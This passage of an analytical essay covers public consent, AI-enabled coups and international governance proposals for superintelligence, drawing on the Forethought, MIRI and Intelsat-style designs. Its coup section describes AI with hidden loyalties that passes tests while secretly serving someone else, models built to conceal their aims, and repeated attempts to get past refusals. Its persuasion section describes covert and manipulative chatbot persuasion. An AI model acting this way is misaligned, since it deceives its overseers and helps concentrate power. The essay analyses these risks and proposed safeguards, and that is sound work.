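In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Where policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. This suggests that public opinion influences policy, although politicians may sometimes have led the public.

Page later reached a gloomier conclusion with Martin Gilens in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared the answers to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies with what the government did over the next four years. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. After they accounted for what wealthy people and organised interest groups wanted, average citizens' preferences had almost no separate effect.

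Critics think the second finding is easy to overstate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class. The 43% figure is less open to this criticism because it doesn't depend on separating the influence of groups that usually want the same thing.

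Support for mandatory AI standards is around 80%, so by this measure the odds of getting them within four years would be a little below even. The lack of a law in 2026 is therefore to be expected even if public opinion has its usual influence. American institutions make any new law hard to pass. In April 2013, about 90% of Americans favoured background checks for more gun purchases, but the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60. Agreement between the two parties' voters is not enough to pass a law either. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) argues that Congress would find more common ground if the public had more influence, which implies that voters agree more often than their representatives do.

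Public opinion blocks laws more easily than it produces them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The Senate, responding to opposition from states and the public, had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove such a measure from a budget bill. But in December 2025 Trump bypassed legislators with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

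The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is a useful comparison because it also asked a president to stop racing a rival. Polls found that more than 70% of Americans favoured a mutual, verifiable halt to building nuclear weapons. In 1982, voters approved the idea in nine of the ten states that held a ballot on it, and those votes were much closer to consent than any AI poll is. President Ronald Reagan refused, arguing that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, and won re-election easily in 1984. Yet he began to speak more about arms control, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed. If it did help, public pressure took about five years to have much effect and also depended on a Soviet leader willing to negotiate.

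Public opinion may hinder a joint process more than a decisive act. An American treaty to limit AI would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and later governments would have to keep enforcing it, so its supporters would need strong public backing for years. A president would not need to ask the public before ordering a covert attack.

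## How AI could replace human cooperation or manufacture consent

A president who bypasses the public still needs officers, lawyers and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader could act without them. A leader who still needed people might use AI to win them over. Either development would weaken the practical case against a decisive act without giving anyone the right to carry one out.

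### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts, like Gene Sharp, from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, planning and hacking, and can control robots as well as computers. A ruler with enough of this AI could do without most of the people whose refusal to cooperate now matters. The report is about seizing power at home, but the same abilities would help with decisive action against foreign projects.

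One danger is AI that openly serves a single leader. Forethought does not expect this by default, because people would press for government and military AI to follow the law. But a head of state often also commands the armed forces and has a plausible reason to want obedience. One of the report's scenarios doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup. A military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict.

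AI could also have a hidden loyalty, passing its tests and appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, although Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still easy to discover. Senior executives at a leading developer are best placed to create a hidden loyalty, particularly once AI does most of the research and few employees see how the company trains its models.

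Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter far more if AI were rapidly improving itself. A decisive act depends on this kind of exclusive access, because the actor needs much better AI than everyone else. A project preparing for a decisive act would therefore also create the conditions for a coup.

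Replacing people with obedient AI makes it much less likely that somebody will stop an act. In the earlier example, an act that needed fifty people, each 95% likely to cooperate, succeeded about 8% of the time. If AI took over the work of forty-five of them, the remaining five would all cooperate about 77% of the time. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would also fall, from about 40% to about 5%.

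### Rules, audits and shared access

Forethought recommends that developers and governments agree on rules before AI can do much to help with a coup. They would write the rules into contracts and the documents that specify how a model should behave. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone create hidden loyalties. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should use systems from several independent developers. Outside auditors should have access to a model's internal workings and training data so they can check for hidden loyalties. Developers should share most capabilities with the public, and the dangerous ones with several trusted parties, such as auditors and legislators.

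A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and that many people who would seize power if it were easy would not work to make it easy. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon weakens the point about suppliers, because the government could not change the contract alone but could punish the company and buy from another.

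The rules would also have to work nearly every time. If a model refuses an illegal request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A human officer would remember the first attempt and might report it. Forethought therefore wants developers to log and review how people use their systems, and wants AI to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

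Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks require it. A merger could slow the race between companies and improve security. But nobody outside the project would have the expertise to check its AI, and there would be no comparable system to monitor it.

### States that no longer need their citizens

People could lose their leverage over their governments without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people largely because they need them to pay taxes, work and fight. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought this need did much to make states more inclusive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

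AI could end a government's need for its citizens' cooperation without changing their legal rights. About 60% of American national output goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would go to AI's owners, and governments would tax them instead of workers. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters. Police and soldiers restrain a government today because they can refuse orders, and because it cannot safely mistreat the communities they come from. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew.

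Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make this hard to prevent. A country that kept people in these roles could fall behind one that automated them, so its leaders might automate the roles too, even if they understood the danger.

The closest precedent for governments that AI makes less dependent on their citizens is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison and proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It overstates the case by wrongly claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so the comparison suggests that such governments withhold power, not that they let people starve. Norway was already a stable democracy when it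 found oil, and it remained one.

A tax on AI would not restore citizens' leverage either, because it would make the state more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that redistribution in general can protect people's incomes but also gives the state economic power over them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Voters or a war could interrupt it while people still had leverage. These scenarios would probably also unfold slowly compared with a decisive act. A government planning a one-night attack would hardly care who paid its taxes that year, but it would care afterwards if it had to enforce a ban for decades and its citizens could wear it down by going on strike or refusing to pay taxes.

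### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

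The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

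The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The coaching took another eight hours and included a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when claims were false.

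In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence. But among participants who returned five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations.

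These participants had agreed to have the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

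This is reassuring about covert influence on an ordinary topic, but less so about a decisive act. If somebody disabled most of the world's AI projects, many people would ask a chatbot what had happened, so nobody would need to steer them towards the subject. The chatbots that still worked might all belong to whoever had disabled the others.

So far there is little sign of such large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive AI, but that nobody has evidence of it working in practice. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages in 2026, mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Reach is also a serious limit. If a fifth of voters had a conversation that moved opinion by 21 points,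 the overall shift would be about 4 points, which could decide a close vote but would not turn a hostile country into a supportive one.

### Whether manufactured consent counts

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, AI could help people give real consent. Someone who learns facts about superintelligence from a chatbot and then supports a ban has consented at least as well as someone who read the same facts in a newspaper.

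A persuader with powerful AI could easily fall short of this standard. Few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. Telling the AI to provide only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the damage. But these remedies require a developer who insists on accuracy or a critic who can still reach the audience, and an actor with the only advanced AI might allow neither.

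The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it results from the power being justified. An actor that used its monopoly on AI to persuade people to accept the monopoly would fail this test. It might fail even if everything it said were true, because it would have decided which arguments people heard. Support won after a decisive act is also defective, because people can no longer prevent the act by saying no.

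A useful test of consent is whether people would still agree if they knew how the actor had persuaded them. The evidence is mixed on whether disclosure weakens persuasion by AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on all 60 British issues it examined, although a simple label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a brief warning helps. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken its effect. The AI in that study was persuasive mainly because it offered evidence. Agreement is much more like consent when it survives disclosure because the evidence is good than when it depends on secrecy.

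Manufactured consent could still work, because soldiers and voters act on what they believe, whatever produced the belief. A temporary majority might last long enough to pass a law or keep people from protesting during the act. Enforcing a ban for years would be harder, since only about a seventh of AI's effect on opinion remained after several months. The actor would have to keep persuading people, and each attempt would risk exposure. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that Americans and Britons judge political outreach less favorably when it tries to persuade and when it uses AI. Rival governments would be even harder to win over, because they would look at what the actor could do to them.

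### Building AI that refuses unlawful orders

Legislatures approve budgets, officials sign contracts and courts hear challenges, so people will have many chances to set conditions before AI replaces soldiers and officials. But each step towards replacing them can look harmless. An official who would refuse to carry out an illegal attack might approve software that carries one out years later.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the law to require that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings refuse illegal orders and be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Without this limit, a government could staff itself with what they call "AI henchmen". Punishment after the event is a weak restraint on governments, partly because officials often have legal immunity, and AI agents do not fear prison. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*,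 O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore consider it essential to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, prefer legal limits to moral ones because democratic legislatures enact laws, whereas a developer's moral principles have no such authority, and because courts can settle disputes about what a law means. The workshop's participants also raised difficulties, including how strictly AI should apply laws that people enforce loosely, and whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI.

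Law-following AI would restrain a company much more than a president. It would refuse a company's order to damage competitors' computers, which is a crime. But it might help attack Chinese data centres if the president had met the legal requirements for a covert operation. An AI with only legal limits would carry out a lawful order that a human officer might refuse as outrageous. Such systems would replace officials' own sense of who has the right to decide with a check on whether the order is legal. That check may give no clear answer when courts disagree, as they did over Anthropic.

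A defence department might also object to buying AI that can refuse, as the Pentagon's fears about Claude suggest. A legal requirement on every supplier would help, because no company would then be imposing its own policy, and the department could not avoid the limit by choosing a competitor.

AI could also strengthen oversight. Forethought suggests that systems from different developers could monitor each other, and a few legislative staff with good AI could examine far more government records than they can today. This works best when the overseers' AI is about as capable as the systems they are checking, so it works badly against an actor with a long lead in AI, who is also the most able to carry out a decisive act.

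### Which restraints would weaken first

Engineers and analysts inside AI projects would probably be the first to lose the power to block a project by refusing to work on it, because they work on computers and their employers have strong reasons to automate AI research. They are also among the people most likely to notice a secret plan, so replacing them would deprive outsiders of an early source of warning. Officials who mainly read, write and make decisions could be next. Soldiers, technicians and factory workers would probably keep their leverage longer, because replacing them takes robots as well as software. People could therefore lose the power to block an act that relied on hacking sooner than one that needed bombing or inspections.

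Courts and legislatures could keep their formal powers after losing much of their influence. A ruling against a president matters because officials obey it, and AI that put the president's orders first would not obey it. Voters could still remove a government as long as somebody enforced election results. Their leverage as workers and taxpayers would shrink only as AI took over the economy.

Rival states with their own weapons would probably restrain the leader the longest. Replacing American officials with AI would not disarm China, for example, because its nuclear missiles don't depend on them. To remove this restraint, the leader would have to disable nearly all of a rival's weapons at once or reliably defend against them. Forethought thinks that very rapid progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others, but that would take far more than an obedient AI workforce.

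Until then, removing restraints at home could provoke rivals. In the earlier example, a rival would attack if it put the chance of domination above 10%, and it waited because its estimate was 7.5%. That estimate assumed a 30% chance that the leader would use a decisive strategic advantage to dominate others. If the leader then used AI to replace the officers and officials who might have refused, the rival could raise that 30% to 60%. Its estimate of the chance of domination would double to 15%, and it would do better to attack. If the rival had also automated its own forces, fewer people on either side could refuse to start the war.

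## How legitimate and workable the joint alternatives are

A joint process can lack the consent of some of those it affects. Three detailed proposals for sharing control of advanced AI differ widely in whose agreement they need and in what happens to those who refuse.

### A ban governed by two countries

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft fifteen articles that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control a superintelligence.

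The treaty's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and training with more than 10²² would need approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because developers could otherwise build better systems every year within the same limits.

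An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, so each member could veto any decision. Other governments could join the treaty without joining the Council, which could then amend the treaty without their agreement. By contrast, an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the draft often cites as a precedent, needs a majority of all the parties and binds only those that ratify it. Even a medium-sized training run in France would normally need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

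Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council could respond quickly and that no agreement would work without the United States and China. They also expect that it might admit other countries. The vetoes fix the main flaw of the Baruch Plan, which was that the Soviet Union could expect a hostile majority to outvote it. But the vetoes protect only the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people.

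Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the treaty, and would need permission to sell those countries most other modern chips. Any member could also take "protective actions" if it had credible evidence that a country, inside or outside the treaty, was working towards superintelligence. These actions range from sabotage by hacking to military attacks on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a member could skip those steps in an emergency.

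The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. A country with a thousand H100 chips could exceed the upper limit in about twelve days. Members could therefore attack it for training a model with less computation than DeepSeek used for one it gave away. Leaving the treaty would not protect a country, because members could still attack it afterwards. A departing country would also have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

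International law gives little support for this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. A defender of the draft could reply that the Charter's drafters were not thinking of a technology that might kill everyone. That reply is good when a country is close to superintelligence, but poor when the country only wants modern chips without signing the treaty.

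These provisions bring the treaty close to permitting a decisive act. A member could attack without the Council's prior approval. The Council would review the attack afterwards and could penalise misuse, but only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against themselves. Each could also veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting their satellite surveillance and other intelligence-gathering, and by giving both countries all of the treaty organisation's data.

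The draft is in one respect fairer than the NPT, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The United States and China would have to obey the same limits as everyone else, and they would give up the most. Almost every country joined the NPT despite its inequality, so governments do accept unequal treaties when they get something in return. But if a country joined the new agreement mainly to avoid losing modern chips, its signature would be weak evidence that it considered the agreement legitimate.

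### A project owned by allies

Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill proposed a different model in 2025, based on Intelsat, an organisation that a group of mostly Western countries created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States had the technology and initially owned 61%. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), explicitly a work in progress, turns the idea into a draft treaty for a project to build AGI and later superintelligence.

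The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. All members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. Votes would depend on ownership:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
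| Countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later investors | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The most important ones, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The allies could block the United States on those questions but could never outvote it. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and the project excluded their shares when counting votes, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only remaining limit on the United States would be the need for six founders to agree.

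The founders have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought admits that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but suggests it may be the only feasible way to avoid leaving control to one country. It thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but much less likely to happen.

Other countries would be in good standing if they agreed not to train frontier models. In return they would get cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the reserved 10%. Half of that 10% would go to countries equally and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the project. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a board seat, so India would have to buy more shares to get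 one. Countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

This offer is better for outsiders than the two-country treaty, because it includes money and does not threaten them with attack. Still, a country that could not build advanced AI itself would have little real choice about accepting, like a worker offered a contract in a town with only one employer.

China is the hardest case. Forethought assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China can join more easily later. But China would then face a permanent American majority, much as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat, and in 1971 it set up a rival organisation with its allies. That did the Americans no harm, but a rival superintelligence project would defeat the purpose of the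 joint one. If China stayed out, it would see the United States racing towards superintelligence with eight allies, and would have only the project's promise that it was safe.

The safeguards against the United States are more convincing because they depend less on trust. Every founder would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock a model. However, half the data centres would be in the United States, and a government that seized them while a model was running might find a way to keep it.

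The founders would negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat also began with interim rules, and the United States gave up some control when it negotiated the permanent ones. But the United States needed other countries as customers for the satellites. A country with a superintelligence might not need anybody, so its allies would do better to settle the permanent terms before the project succeeds. The allies' strongest bargaining tool is today's chip supply chain. Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines to persuade the United States to join at all.

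### Shares that anyone can buy

Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI under a government's safety rules, and people and institutions worldwide could buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this would include more of the world than a national project. It would also be practical if AGI is close, because company law and stock markets already exist.

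The model gives foreigners a reason to tolerate the leading project. A government that owns part of a company loses money if it sabotages the company and can expect some of the profits if the company succeeds. In the earlier formula for preventive attack, ownership lowers *V*, the rival's loss if somebody else wins.

Buying shares is a narrow form of consent. Investors accept a financial risk in return for a possible profit, while people who do not invest face any risk of extinction without having agreed to anything. The poorer half of the world's population owns only about 2% of the world's wealth, so they could buy little influence. Even large investors may not get much, because founders of some technology companies hold shares with extra votes, which is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta.

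Foreign shareholders would also depend on the courts of the company's home country, whose government might be the greatest threat to their rights. An American president can already block foreign investments on national security grounds, and would be unlikely to let Chinese state funds buy a large part of a leading AI company. Open ownership could make the leading company less frightening, but it would not by itself stop a careless competitor. Some government would still have to restrain the other companies.

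### Whether wider participation improves decisions

Joint processes may also lead to better decisions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* (2026) argues that open procedures do this because the people affected contribute information. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a similar argument for democracy in 2006, using the example of village groups that managed forests in South Asia. Women gathered much of the firewood and knew a great deal about the forests, but the groups often excluded them. Some groups then banned firewood collection without providing another source of fuel, and women broke the rules because they had to cook.

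Similarly, American planners of an attack on AI hardware might not know that a hospital network or an electricity grid in another country relied on the data centre they meant to disable, but the operators of that network or grid would. This argument is weaker for the technical question of whether a particular AI is dangerous, because few people have relevant knowledge and many of them work for the companies involved. Consultation can also warn the target.

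Independent judgements are useful even when all the judges are experts. Suppose an intelligence agency has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless project and a 10% chance of missing a dangerous one. If three independent agencies with these error rates must all agree before anyone acts, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.1%, but the chance of missing a real danger rises to 27%. If two out of three are enough, each chance is about 3%. Requiring some agreement therefore makes decisions more accurate, but giving everyone a veto may not. In practice, agencies share sources and can make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

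None of the three designs makes much use of this advantage. Having many countries sign a treaty improves decisions only if those countries can change them. The Executive Council could invite other countries to its discussions but would not have to, and the treaty's other members would otherwise meet only every three years to review the treaty. In the Intelsat-style project, the United States could make most decisions without listening to anyone.

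### When a moratorium serves a country's interests

A country might also accept a moratorium purely out of self-interest. Suppose that two countries can either race to superintelligence or agree to stop. Compared with a moratorium that holds, extinction is a loss of 10, domination by the rival is a loss of 5 and winning the race is a gain of 5. A race causes extinction with probability *p*. If it does not, the country wins with probability *w*. Racing is then worth

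5(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1) − 10*p*.

Under a moratorium, the country's main fear is that its rival will secretly continue alone. If the probability of this is *h* and the secret project is as dangerous as a race, the expected loss is *h*[10*p* + 5(1 − *p*)]. The moratorium is better for the country if this loss is smaller than the loss from racing. The table gives the highest chance of successful cheating that the country should accept.

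| Country's chance of winning the race | Extinction risk of 10% | Extinction risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 78% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 80% | Should always race | 14% |

The payoffs are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Two equal rivals can both gain from a moratorium if inspectors catch most cheating, even if they think the danger is moderate. A country that is confident of winning and thinks the risk is only 10% should refuse, however good the inspections are. Legitimacy plays no part in this calculation, so a government that cared only about these payoffs would ignore a treaty's fairness when deciding whether to sign or break it.

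Inspections would also become harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 120 in four years. They think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They therefore want to ban some research as well as large training runs, although the research ban would be much harder to check.

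Their plan also assumes that existing AI systems are not good enough to advance AI research substantially by themselves. This was reasonable in August 2025, but AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what existing models are doing, which is harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one.

### The precedent of virus research

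Wentworth objected to a joint process because governments have not even banned gain-of-function research on viruses. The record largely supports this. In 2014, the United States stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, but in 2017 it allowed funding again under a new review system. The COVID-19 pandemic then killed millions of people, and American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory. In May 2025, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with poor oversight. He also suspended such funding at home until officials had written new rules. These measures restrict public money but do not generally ban private research or bind other governments.

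A ban on advanced AI might be easier to enforce than a ban on modifying viruses, even though AI has a far richer industry behind it. Biologists can modify viruses in an ordinary laboratory, whereas frontier AI still needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments may also care more about a technology that could let a rival dominate them, although this gives them a reason to race as well as to ban it.

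Successful bans have usually required governments to give up less. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for prohibiting a technology before anyone uses it, but armies could easily do without those weapons. The 1972 convention against biological weapons banned something that the Soviet Union valued more. The convention did not provide for regular inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme after signing.

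The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a more encouraging example. Every country eventually joined. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, as both the treaty and the Intelsat-style project would do for AI. But it also paid poorer countries to switch to other chemicals, and gave them as many seats as richer countries on the committee that managed the money. Most people can therefore regard an arrangement as fair even if it puts pressure on outsiders, as long as those outsiders get real influence when they join. But companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would have nothing equivalent.

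### The slowdown calls and the antitrust suit

In 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies publicly supported slowing development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

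The plaintiffs have a difficult case if their only evidence is statements. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but competitors can express similar opinions without having agreed to anything. They can also lobby together for regulation, even if it would reduce competition. A private agreement to delay new models would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Companies that jointly hold back a product may be doing it for safety or to raise prices, and their customers cannot easily tell which.

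The suit therefore points to a real problem with a joint process run by companies. Nobody has given the companies the right to decide how quickly the rest of the world gets a technology, and an agreement among four of them does not create it. A government could authorise such an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Government approval would protect the companies from antitrust claims, but it would not reassure people who worry about losing to China unless foreign developers joined the slowdown.

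### What the United States and China have agreed

China called the warnings about AI fear-mongering. It had some reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown that froze everyone's current position would preserve the American lead. But the Chinese government was also willing to talk. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the two countries had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes discussions between their officials in September, a few days before Xi Jinping visited Washington.

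At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They nevertheless set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In the announcements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue" and promises the exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are specifically about systems far beyond human ability.

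On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

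Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result for AI was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen (2026) reported at the end of November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

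The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI at several levels and set up a warning channel whose rules are not public. Their leaders reached the military understanding themselves, but it would do little to prevent a decisive act. Bessent first described it as requiring humans in "any military decisions" and later as requiring that no "major military operation" start without a human. The second version would allow a president to order an AI to disable China's data centres, and it would not guarantee officers or engineers a chance to refuse.

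Meanwhile, both countries continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had explained his reluctance to add guardrails by saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. The simple model predicts this behavior from a country confident of winning.

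The events of 2026 therefore support much of Wentworth's objection. Neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI can become, although company leaders, voters and a rival head of state asked for more caution. But the objection is weaker than it was in 2022, when the two governments had no regular talks on AI. Scher and colleagues' plan would start with transparency and confidence-building, and a working incident channel would be a modest step of that kind. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

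The talks also rest on very little public consent. They involve the same two countries that would control the proposed treaty, and everyone else has to rely on them. Neither country's legislature has approved the military understanding as a treaty, so either leader could abandon it without asking anyone.

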